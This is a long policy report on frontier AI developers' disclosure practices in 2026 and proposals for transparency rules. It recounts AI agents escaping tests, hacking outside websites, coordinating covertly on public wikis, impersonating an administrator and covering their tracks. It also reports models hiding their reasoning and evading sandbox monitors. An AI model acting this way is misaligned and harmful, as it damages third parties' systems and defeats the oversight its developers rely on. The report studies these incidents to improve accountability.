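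The attack didn't help the agents. Many of them had tasks that may have been impossible. They already had the answers they needed, but wrongly believed that the grader would also check how they had found them. OpenAI eventually regained control by stopping the tests and quarantining the model, but for more than a week nobody at the company knew they had lost it.

OpenAI had missed several chances to notice. One team had seen the message board in late May, about six weeks before the break-in. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July 5 outage did not know that the board existed or why it mattered, and concedes that it should have responded faster to some early signals. That is a serious failure, but it looks more like poor internal communication than concealment. Once the company had traced the attack to its own agents, it said so within about a day. It later published a detailed technical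 report, which Platformer pointed out it had no legal duty to do.

### Incidents that came out late

OpenAI was much slower with an earlier intrusion. On June 19, Australian time, one of its agents researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the aftermath from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government gave to parliament.

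OpenAI's security team had documented the intrusion by August 12, after a retrospective review. It emailed the government on September 10, 29 days later, at an address for tip-offs from the public. The email said that the model had read parts of internal program files and settings, but that OpenAI had found no evidence that it reached patient records. Australian officials then took nine days to get news of the email to the prime minister's office.

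The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). OpenAI said it wanted to finish investigating so that it could give agencies a detailed account (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June*). It now accepts that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. According to Görgen, OpenAI published a list of incidents days after the email, alongside its own protocol for reporting them, and left the Medicare intrusion off the list. OpenAI's explanation addresses the wait before September 10 but not this omission.

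*OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) recounts a second case that looks similar. In early September, four outside researchers found that OpenAI agents had spent weeks exchanging thousands of messages on public wikis while working on a web research test. Nolan (2026) reported that OpenAI had failed to disclose that a swarm of its agents hijacked a German wiki site, and that the company confirmed this only after the news agency Reuters broke the story. Unnamed employees said they had known about it for weeks.

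OpenAI learned of other incidents from outsiders. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, found that agents had probed websites for weaknesses during routine tasks that only called for public data (Kovacs, 2026, *OpenAI Agents Probed Websites for Vulnerabilities While Fetching Public Data*). Soon afterwards, OpenAI said that its agents had gained unauthorised access that summer to websites of the US Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets. The agencies said that no private data had leaked (Elliott and Huo, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI agents probed federal websites without the company's knowledge*). Görgen credits Transluce with finding intrusions that OpenAI had missed.

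On September 30, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) reported two more incidents, both failed hacking attempts, one on a US Education Department site and one on Canada's national archive. Transluce does not confidently attribute these to OpenAI, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Agents Probed US Education Department and Canadian Archive Sites, Researchers Say* (2026). The researchers worked from data on two public web services, one of them a Portuguese web archive that agents had used to send requests. Their method shows that outsiders can sometimes catch misbehaving agents without the developer's help. But it works only if the agents leave traces on the public internet, and it would not reveal a model tampering with its own company's network.

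### Similar incidents at other companies

Anthropic began reviewing its own tests on July 23, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and published the results a week later. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which a Claude model gained unauthorised access to another organisation's systems. Alspach (2026) reports in *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* that one model got into a live database, another published malicious software that 15 real systems downloaded, and a third scanned about 9,000 targets.

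GovTech's *Anthropic Discloses Three Unauthorized AI Cyber Intrusions* reports that the earliest of these cases dated from April and that neither Anthropic nor the affected organisations had noticed anything. Muncaster's (2026) *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* covers a fourth case, which Anthropic disclosed in September. Anthropic told the public promptly once it looked for such cases, but it started looking only after a rival's embarrassment prompted it to.

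Google and Meta have also disclosed that models escaped from tests and attacked other systems. OpenAI has reported the most incidents, more than a dozen, according to 杨 (2026), in *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*, a Chinese summary of New York Times reporting. Kokotajlo blames the company's weak security and careless training, and adds that its rivals are not much better. The counts are hard to compare because a company that searches less will find fewer incidents. Anthropic found its first three cases by checking about 141,000 test runs, whereas OpenAI's review covered billions of runs, and outside researchers were also searching for OpenAI's agents.

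The developers had also shared bad news before the summer. In May, the research group METR published an assessment of AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all of which gave it access to their most capable internal models and extensive non-public information. According to The Decoder, the assessment listed 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, including escaping from sandboxes and trying to cover their tracks. Such disclosure is hard to reconcile with a general policy of secrecy. The companies seem more willing to discuss misbehaviour as a research finding than to tell a website's owner that their agent has broken into the site.

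### Staff who objected

Months before the Hugging Face attack, two OpenAI employees warned top executives by email that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The employees say OpenAI added no new security protocols. Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) reprints this account from the New York Times, whose reporters saw the messages.

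OpenAI's own later findings suggest that the warning was justified. The company had built monitors that read a model's written reasoning and flag dangerous plans, but did not run them on the tests that led to the attack. It estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The estimate may be too favourable, since OpenAI improved its monitors after it knew what to look for. The employees may not have had those same tests in mind, but they objected to poor monitoring during testing, which was part of what went wrong.

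Their managers' answer is also the clearest known example of racing putting pressure on safety. According to the employees, the managers told them there was a release date to meet, and nobody said they were wrong about the monitoring.

OpenAI says it takes every such report seriously and has internal channels for raising concerns, but that it needs to improve faster. Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) traces complaints about the company's security to before the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022. Independent security researchers told the Times that OpenAI at first disregarded their warnings too, including about bugs that exposed employees' internal messages.

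The dismissal of three safety researchers in the autumn is harder to judge. In an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say they had worked with outside safety organisations within the company's rules at the time. They deny leaking a story about new models that would be harder to monitor. Wang also says a sensitive executive email reached them only because the IT department had failed to remove an old access permission.

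The letter gives only their side, and OpenAI may have had good reasons. In the company's favour, the three also write that until then they could disagree openly and management encouraged them to consult outside experts. Their main complaint is that colleagues no longer know what they may say to whom. This could make future warnings less likely, but it doesn't show that managers overruled the three on a question of safety.

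The known dissent at Anthropic is public and concerns the company's whole strategy. The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September and wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Anthropic's Evan Hubinger agreed with Coxon about the danger and added that the company does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", though he thinks it is trying its best. It is to Anthropic's credit that a senior employee could write this openly, but outsiders cannot tell from open criticism whether management acts on it.

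The latest warnings concern unreleased models. On November 24, Axios reported that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released, and that some want to stop training new ones. VandeHei and Allen write that Amodei has since confirmed part of this. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe and that the company may slow down or hold back. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could delay releases.

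In this case, managers and worried staff seem to agree at least in part, so it is not a clear example of executives overruling objections. It is disturbing, though, that employees had to tell journalists about the dangers of models that the public cannot examine. This is close to what Kokotajlo predicted, except that the secret leaked.

### Promises that developers have weakened

Anthropic's first safety policy, from 2023, committed the company to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle, whatever its competitors did. In February 2026 it dropped that unilateral commitment, arguing that if a careful developer stops alone, less careful ones will set the pace and nobody will be safer.

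The argument is reasonable and fits the models of racing described earlier, but Anthropic's rivals were also racing in 2023, when it made the promise. A commitment to stop regardless of the competition is valuable only if the company keeps it when rivals are racing, and this one lasted less than three years. Anthropic did change its policy openly, which is better than leaving in place a promise it no longer intended to honour.

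The change later became part of a wider attack on the company. On November 18, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", on the grounds that it warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, in The Next Web, reported that the signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster. More than 1,000 people signed within a week. Because their motives differed so much, the number of signatures is weak evidence of how dangerous Anthropic is. The inconsistency described in the statement is real, though Anthropic would answer that a safety-minded company should be among the leaders.

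OpenAI's reported decision to break up its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, is weaker evidence because other staff may have taken over the work.

### When developers have slowed down

Developers have also delayed work voluntarily. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (a stage of training in which models learn from rewards) on the latest models it meant to release, and moved staff to safety and security work. In late August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

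Despite the pause, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which it promoted as a "generational leap", on September 3, about a week after publishing its report on the incident. Görgen notes that OpenAI suffered a new intrusion by its agents on September 20, despite its new safeguards. Later that month, it shelved the October release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. In *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, Reuters quoted safety chief Saachi Jain as saying that the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The model reportedly deceived people more and had trouble keeping to the tasks it had permission to do. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

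OpenAI's decision to give up a finished model in the middle of a race cost it real money, and is the best evidence that a safety test can override a release date there. But the decision came after the attack, a global debate and the first lawsuit, so it may reflect public scrutiny more than the company's normal habits.

Anthropic's restraint is smaller and harder to assess. Amodei wrote in November that the company had pushed back its release schedule for frontier models and delayed pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, on its next model by six weeks. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the delay it would have needed anyway. Jackson and Ford had criticised Anthropic in August for not responding when OpenAI announced its pause, even though Anthropic had spoken in favour of pausing development. A company that slows down has less reason to do so again if its closest rival says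 nothing.

All these delays lasted weeks or months, and the companies alone decided when to end them. They show that developers can slow down when they are alarmed enough, but not that a developer would keep waiting while a rival overtook it.

### Whether developers exaggerate the danger

Many people suspect that companies talk up the risk because it makes their products sound powerful. Constellation Research asked in the headline of *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* whether the disclosure reflected "real worry or marketing". An AI that can break into a database by accident may appeal to a customer who wants to test their own defences. Others suspect a political motive. David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's council of science and technology advisers, accuses Amodei of seeking rules that large companies can afford to follow but startups can't.

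The incidents are real. Hugging Face announced the attack before OpenAI knew it was responsible. Australian officials confirmed the weakness in the Medicare portal, and Transluce found its evidence without OpenAI's help. The outside researchers who investigated the July attack took no payment from OpenAI. OpenAI also has little to gain from advertising the incidents, since a legal advocacy group has sued it under California's anti-hacking law.

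OpenAI was slow to disclose both the Medicare break-in and the message boards on the wikis. Hype cannot explain the delay, because a company that wanted to frighten people into buying its product would have publicised both.

Nobody outside the labs can check Amodei's forecast that swarms of agents might soon be able to seize the internet, and even if he believes it, he benefits when investors do too. Even Anthropic's prospectus is ambiguous evidence, because lawyers advise companies to list every conceivable risk so that shareholders can't later sue for having been misled. But researchers who resign over the danger, as Coxon did, aren't promoting a product, and many experts outside the companies also consider the risk serious. Newton (2026), in *The AI warnings are coming from inside the lab*, sensibly concludes that the labs are lousy messengers on safety but that it would be foolish to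 ignore them.

A company can also benefit from both exaggerating what its AI will become and concealing incidents. Talk of a future superintelligence raises the company's value, while news of a recent break-in brings lawsuits and anger from ministers. It therefore makes sense to discount the forecasts somewhat and ask harder questions about the incidents.

### Which charges the record supports

The evidence is strongest for the charge that developers withhold information. Government documents show that OpenAI waited 29 days after recording the Medicare intrusion to disclose it, and the company admits that it should have spoken sooner. The charge that developers overrule their staff rests mainly on one email exchange at OpenAI, but reporters saw the emails and the concern proved justified. Anthropic did weaken a major promise, but it did so openly and gave a reason. There is almost no evidence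 that the leading developers publicly deny the risk.

None of these charges covers the most common failure of 2026, which was that the companies did not know what their own models had done. OpenAI took nine days to recognise its agents' attack on Hugging Face, and Anthropic took months to find its first cases. A law requiring them to report everything they knew would not have revealed those intrusions earlier.

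## What outsiders would need to be told

AI developers published a lot about their safety work in 2026, but outsiders could not check most of it. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies' claims about loss of control are too general to confirm or refute, and that no company covers all the important questions. Cotra, who works at METR, would therefore like outside evaluators to spend less effort verifying those claims and more producing their own evidence. Nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. If a company reports a good score on an alignment test, outsiders can't easily tell whether the model behaves well in general or has only learned to do well on such tests.

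Disclosure should therefore include what a company would have to measure, as well as what its managers already know. The information also has to reach someone who can use it.

### Why published information often changes nothing

Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil studied disclosure rules in other industries in *Full Disclosure* (2007). They use the term "targeted transparency" for laws that make companies publish specific facts in a standard form to reduce a particular risk. Such a law works only if people receive the information while they are making a choice, understand it, and choose differently because of it. The company must then notice the change and respond by reducing the risk.

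Restaurant hygiene grading is a famous example, but the evidence that it reduced illness did not hold up. In 1998, Los Angeles County began making restaurants display their inspection grade, usually A, B or C, where customers would see it before sitting down. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie, 2003) found that inspection scores rose, customers became more attentive to hygiene, and hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by about 20%. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader, 2019) used better data and found the same apparent fall in illness in other southern California counties that had not changed their grading. The region had suffered the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history shortly before the grades were introduced, so illness would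 have dropped anyway.

A simple restaurant grade that customers saw at the right moment may therefore have had no effect on illness. Disclosure is harder to make effective for AI, because a diner can eat somewhere else, but nobody can opt out of the consequences of a model that a company uses internally. The most important readers are those who can make a developer change course, such as regulators, insurers, large customers and the developer's own staff. Each disclosure needs to be aimed at a particular reader and reach them before they make a decision.

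### Kokotajlo's proposals

Kokotajlo made his first proposals with Dean Ball, a policy analyst who is more sceptical of AI regulation. In *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development*, published in Time in October 2024, they asked developers to tell the public when they first observe a major new capability, even in a model they have not released. Developers would also publish the goals and principles they train their models to follow, and their safety cases, which are written arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. The fourth proposal was legal protection for whistleblowers. It's encouraging that Kokotajlo and Ball agreed on this list despite their different views of regulation.

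His April 2025 essay for the AI Futures Project proposes more openness. Chief executives would promise not to train AGI in secret. Once a company's models reached a certain score on agreed tests, it would keep a public leaderboard of its best internal results on every important capability. At least ten thousand outside researchers would get monitored access to every model the company was still using internally, to look for misalignment and do safety research. The company would keep its safety case up to date and invite public comment, and employees could post criticisms online without needing permission.

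Kokotajlo expects this to bring 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower to the problem. Replacing a few dozen insiders with ten thousand outsiders would multiply the headcount by several hundred, but most of them would know less about the model and have less time to study it. He is less confident in these policies than in his account of the danger. The leaderboard would be cheap because companies already run the tests, but giving ten thousand people access would be expensive and much riskier.

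In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published *Plan A*, which proposes that the United States and China regulate frontier AI together. *Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026) describes the plan's central idea as letting everyone see roughly anything that any AI researcher can see, including training code, and run any experiment that any AI researcher can run. This might be suitable if the main rivals had already agreed to stop racing, but a company that did it alone would give its competitors the research its business depends on.

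### Six things to disclose

A more modest list would cover six kinds of information. The deadlines below are judgment calls, but outsiders need to receive each kind of information before the decision it informs.

| Disclosure | Who should receive it | How soon | Decision it informs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities of unreleased models | Government and outside evaluators; summary scores for the public | Before wide internal use, and after any large jump | Whether security and monitoring are strong enough for the model |
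| How far AI does the company's research | Government, evaluators and the public | Every quarter | Whether development is outrunning safety work |
| Safety case | Government and evaluators in full; an edited version for the public | Before internal use, and after any major change | Whether the company should use the model in that way |
| Incidents and near misses | Victims immediately; a government body within days; the public after urgent repairs | As soon as staff find them | Whether to stop the activity, and what victims need to fix |
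| Aims and rules for models | Everyone | Before use, and at every change | Whether strange behaviour is a fault, and whether the rules are acceptable |
| Staff dissent | The company's board and outside evaluators | Before the disputed decision takes effect | Whether to trust the safety case |

A capability report should give the best internal model's scores in areas where it could do serious damage, such as hacking and biology. It should also describe what the model has access to inside the company and how hard the testers tried to get it to perform well, because a half-hearted test produces a reassuringly low score. METR has asked developers to share more about internal capabilities even when they don't deploy a model publicly, according to PulseAugur's *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks*. METR concedes that this could give developers a reason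 to avoid discovering risks. Requiring developers to run particular tests would deal with much of that problem.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three measures to show how much of a company's research AI does, and gives a snapshot of each: the share of AI research and development that AI performs, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. The first could reveal recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their successors. But it doesn't show how much faster the research goes. If writing code takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it instantaneous, the research goes at most twice as fast, even if AI writes every line. A useful report would therefore also estimate how much longer the same progress would have taken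 without AI.

In a safety case, a developer can argue that its system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that safeguards would stop it if it tried, or that it can be trusted even though it has the ability (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, *Safety Cases*, 2024). For much more powerful systems, the developer might rely on the judgment of other AI systems that it has reason to trust. A reader should be able to see which argument the developer is making, what evidence supports it, and which findings would make the developer withdraw it. The argument that a system is unable to cause a catastrophe is the easiest to test, but it becomes harder to make as models improve.

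Safety cases are also easy to write badly. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think a promise to write a viable safety case is easier to game than a limit based on a concrete number. Public comment might expose a weak argument, but somebody still has to decide whether the safety case is good enough.

An incident report should say which model was involved, what access it had, what it did, how staff noticed and who might be affected. Near misses should go through the same reporting system, because a way out of a sandbox needs fixing even if the agent that found it didn't use it. Evaluators should also report their own accidents. Moody (2026) reports that agents invented human identities to manipulate people during a security test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body.

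Outsiders can find some of this evidence without a company's help. Bollinger and colleagues identify 12 kinds of trace, including transcripts that users share and network traffic to the few cloud providers that run the most capable models. They think this monitoring is worth building but acknowledge that it can't reliably detect loss of control as it happens. Many of the most revealing traces, such as a model's internal activity logs, belong to the companies.

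Outsiders would need to know the rules a developer trains its models to follow, including the rules for internal models, which may differ from those for public products. Kokotajlo lists questions that a small group might otherwise settle privately, such as whether a model should ever lie for the greater good and whose side it should take if the company and the government disagree. Outsiders who don't know the intended answers can't tell a misaligned model from one that is doing what its developer wanted. These rules should be the easiest item to publish, because they reveal little about how to build a powerful model.

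Objections from staff are easy to collect and can direct outsiders to a problem that no test covers. A report could give each objection and the managers' reply without naming the employees. The number of objections would be a poor measure of danger, since a company that punishes critics will receive few. An evaluator should therefore be able to talk to staff privately, and employees need to know they can speak without losing their jobs.

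### Measuring the pace of progress

Capability tests go out of date as models learn to pass them, which makes it hard to tell how fast AI is advancing. On November 22, OpenAI released a long-running series of measurements that avoids part of this problem. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposes perplexity as a shared measure that developers could use to compare models and set safety standards.

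Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Before training a model to answer questions or carry out tasks, developers train it to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in an enormous amount of text. Testers then give the model text it has not seen and look up the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next. Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that they take the negative natural logarithm of each probability and average the results. The average is called log-perplexity or pretraining loss, and a lower number means better predictions.

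Raschka uses the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose each word is one token, and a model gives "really" a probability of 0.1, "like" 0.5 and "chocolate" 0.2, each based on the words before it. The negative logarithms are 2.30, 0.69 and 1.61, and their average, the log-perplexity, is about 1.54. The perplexity is e^1.54, or about 4.6, which means the model was on average as uncertain as if it had been choosing between 4.6 equally likely words. A better model that gave the three words probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.4 would have a log-perplexity of 1.07 and a perplexity of 2.9.

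overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 on OpenAI's test, GPT-4 had about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. The average (geometric mean) probability given to the correct token therefore rose from 37% to 40% and then 47%. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, where that probability would be about 50%, but does not know what they will be.

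Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, estimate that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take more than two and a half years at the old rate but less than five months at the new one. If the acceleration is real, a fall of that size could happen entirely between a regulator's annual reviews.

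The estimate uses only 13 models and a set of test data from OpenAI's own code. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve may be an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits it had little test data. Measurements on a larger set of unseen text would help settle this.

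### What perplexity misses

The biggest omission is what a developer does after pretraining. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss, but their capability scores were 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz likewise finds that OpenAI's pretraining changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although models learned to reason through long problems in that time. Anyone watching only perplexity would have missed most of that progress.

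Companies also can't compare their numbers directly, because they divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026) says in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which makes its perplexity per token look lower. Suppose one company's model splits a passage into 100 tokens with a log-perplexity of 0.90, and another's splits it into 130 tokens with a log-perplexity of 0.70. The total loss is 90 for the first and 91 for the second, so the second model is slightly worse at predicting the passage even though its score per token is much better. *The weighted perplexity benchmark* describes a correction that divides each model's total loss by the same number of tokens. A neutral body would also have to test every company's models on the same unseen text.

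A company could also game the measure. Larsen and colleagues imagine a capable model that never produces the letter Z. It would give zero probability to any token containing that letter, so its perplexity would be infinite. An auditor would notice this trick, but there may be subtler ones that only someone with access to the training data could find. Even an honest score can mislead. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that the model with the lower perplexity isn't always the more accurate one.

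On December 4, Anthropic's chief science officer responded to Pachocki by publishing the company's own loss curve. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on it. One concern, Lorica reports, is that such a limit would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. A limit on computing power would have a different weakness. Much of the acceleration in AI research seems to come from using computing power more efficiently, according to a METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz, and an outsider who tracked only the amount would miss that progress.

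Kaplan presents the loss curve alongside the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that the index puts models and tests on a common scale of difficulty, so that someone can estimate a model's ability from whichever tests it has taken. The index can pick up gains from reinforcement learning that perplexity misses, but it depends on tests that the best models still fail, and a company can train its models to do well on them. Publishing both numbers would be better than either alone, though neither measures whether a model is aligned or what it has permission to do. Lorica reasonably wants at least as much attention given to how much of the development work AI does and whether people are getting better at monitoring it.

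### What a company cannot see

A developer can't disclose behaviour it has no way to detect. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. Developers commonly use AI monitors that read an agent's actions, its written reasoning, or both, and may block an action before it causes harm.

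Monitoring a model by reading its written reasoning is becoming less reliable. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without writing down any working. The problems would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, whereas earlier models had managed only those that would take about six. If a model can form a plan without writing it down, a monitor that reads its written reasoning can't catch the plan.

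AISI also told models to leave particular content out of their written reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, though they struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. Because the models were instructed to do this, the test does not show how often they would hide their reasoning unprompted.

In another experiment, AISI asked models to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped undetected in 45% of the attempts it made, compared with under 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of the test runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and the monitor caught almost every escape that needed the most complicated actions. The 45% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often a deployed model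 would escape, but the increase since earlier models is worrying.

AISI still considers monitoring useful, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself. Pachocki expects common methods of checking alignment to get worse as perplexity falls further. Developers may therefore have the least understanding of the models that outsiders most need to know about.

Companies that report incident counts also need to estimate what their monitors miss. Otherwise, companies with weak monitoring would look safer than they are. A company could plant examples of bad behaviour in its systems and report what share its monitors caught. It could also report whether the monitors could read the agents' reasoning and how much agent activity went unmonitored.

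### Whether openness speeds up the race

The main objection to disclosure is that it helps rivals. A company that reveals a breakthrough may persuade others that it is possible and attract investors to the same goal. The race model described earlier also implies that developers may take more risk when they know how close their competitors are.

Kokotajlo used to oppose openness because he expected it to cause an intense race, which someone would win by cutting corners on safety or by using AGI to seize power. He now thinks that rivals will race about as hard as they can whether or not they hear of each other's milestones, and that a serious slowdown would require international coordination. He also expects the Chinese government to find out about a secret American project anyway, so secrecy would mainly keep the American public from knowing about it.

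Another reason is that he had underestimated the danger of concentrated power. He had hoped that good people would get to AGI first, but came to believe that even they would be tempted to abuse it. He also stopped treating openness as a single choice. A company can tell the public what its models can do and let scientists study them without releasing the weights, the numbers that would let anyone run the model.

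Kokotajlo's claim that rivals are already going as fast as they can is too strong. OpenAI and Anthropic both delayed work in 2026, and news of a competitor's breakthrough might have shortened those delays. His argument about China is more persuasive when applied to a government with capable spies than to a smaller American company, which might learn a lot from a public leaderboard.

How much a disclosure helps a company's rivals depends on what it reveals. A training method could let a rival copy an advance directly, while a capability score only shows that the advance is possible. A safety case, a report of a near miss or an employee's objection usually does little to speed competitors up. Disclosure can also spread safety methods between companies. Cotra observes that companies learn about each other's safety work mainly from public documents, because legal and social barriers make private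 sharing difficult, but that these documents rarely give enough detail for a competitor to copy a safety method.

OpenAI's publication of its perplexity data is a small test of the objection. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing it gave competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but considered shared safety measures more urgent. Kaplan published Anthropic's curve 12 days later, describing this as "responding in kind". OpenAI's disclosure encouraged Anthropic's, as supporters of openness would hope. Nobody can yet tell whether it also led either company to work faster.

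### Whether it helps attackers

Criminals and hostile governments also read public reports, and an account of how an agent escaped its sandbox might describe a flaw in software that other companies still use. Computer security researchers usually warn the affected companies privately and publish the details after the companies have had time to fix the flaw. This justifies a delay of weeks for technical details, but not for the fact that an incident happened.

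Access to unreleased models is more dangerous. If one in a thousand of Kokotajlo's ten thousand researchers wanted to misuse a model, ten such people would have access to a system that might help them carry out a cyberattack. He would monitor the researchers heavily, which is easier with ten thousand people than with hundreds of millions of customers. A company could also exclude the most dangerous biological knowledge from the models it shares widely, though researchers might then miss problems in the original model.

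Kokotajlo accepts that openness would let bad actors learn some things sooner, but thinks company leaders and officials will exaggerate this risk. They have an incentive to, because secrecy also protects them from embarrassment. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* is more cautious and accepts that transparency sometimes conflicts with security. It asks companies to publish their policies for deciding when to build larger models, for disclosing dangerous capabilities and for reducing the risks of internal use, without revealing everything about the models. Publishing a policy carries little security risk, but outsiders cannot tell from the policy alone whether the company is following it.

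### Too much to read

Companies could also satisfy a disclosure rule by publishing thousands of pages that nobody reads. This is already a problem for specialists. *The situation we are in* quotes METR's account of independent evaluators as "woefully under-resourced" and struggling to read and respond to all of developers' safety claims. If METR can't keep up, a small regulator or an ordinary journalist has little chance.

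Fung, Graham and Weil's work suggests that shorter, more standard reports would help. A regulator could require every company to report the same few numbers in the same units, and to state plainly what had changed since the last report. The evidence could go in an appendix for people who want to check it. Governments would also need to pay for more expert readers. Filling in a standard form can become box-ticking, so evaluators need the freedom to ask questions that aren't on it.

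### Tiers of access

The usual answer to all these objections is to give different people different amounts of information. PulseAugur's summary of METR's proposal mentions sharing information with government bodies, external researchers or trusted intermediaries. The public might get summary scores, rules for models and incident reports, while vetted researchers get monitored access to the models. Government experts and independent evaluators would see the full safety case, including confidential evidence. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) goes further and promises evaluators access similar to that of employees.

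Tiered access protects secrets, but the public has to trust whoever sees those secrets. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR publish its overall conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. METR kept the right to say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any findings depended on them. This is much better than undisclosed redactions, but readers still can't judge the conclusions for themselves.

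Anthropic also decided what to redact from the report. Mowshowitz quotes Nathan Calvin, who had no inside information but suspected that the unredacted version contained Anthropic's equivalent of OpenAI's perplexity scores. If Calvin was right, Anthropic withheld information in early November that it chose to publish a month later. An independent referee could settle disputes over redactions, and redactions could expire after a fixed period, since most commercial secrets in AI lose their value quickly.

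Cotra wants scientists to be able to read an evaluator's report and form their own view. This would also expose evaluators who are incompetent or too friendly to the companies that give them access. A tiered system should therefore publish the verdict and as much of the evidence as it safely can.

### What would have exposed the Hugging Face attack earlier

The attack is a useful test of the list because OpenAI missed several warnings before it. A rule on near misses would probably have helped most. If OpenAI had been required to report near misses to a government body within three days, someone outside the company would have known about the agents' message board by early June. Preparing the report might also have alerted OpenAI's leaders.

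Agents were also active on the German wiki by then. Moody recounts that on May 26 they began making edits under the name of one of the site's administrators, in one case using an account name that differed from the administrator's by a single Cyrillic letter. If OpenAI had known about this and warned the wiki's owner, the owner could have investigated, but it is not clear when the company first knew.

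A safety case for the tests themselves might have prevented the attack. OpenAI would have had to explain why agents with hacking skills and weakened protections could not get online, and how staff would notice if they did. The monitors that read the agents' reasoning were not running, and a competent reviewer would have asked whether they were. Employees had complained about poor monitoring months earlier, and their warning could have led a reviewer to the same question if it had reached anyone outside management.

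Capability scores would have shown only that the models were good at hacking, which was what OpenAI was trying to measure. Neither perplexity nor AI's share of OpenAI's research would have revealed the message board. Published rules would have shown that OpenAI did not intend the attack, but only after it happened.

Prompt disclosure of the evidence would still have mattered afterwards. Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026) complain in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that the public learned only in August, a month after OpenAI's first announcement, that the incident was much worse than the company had implied.

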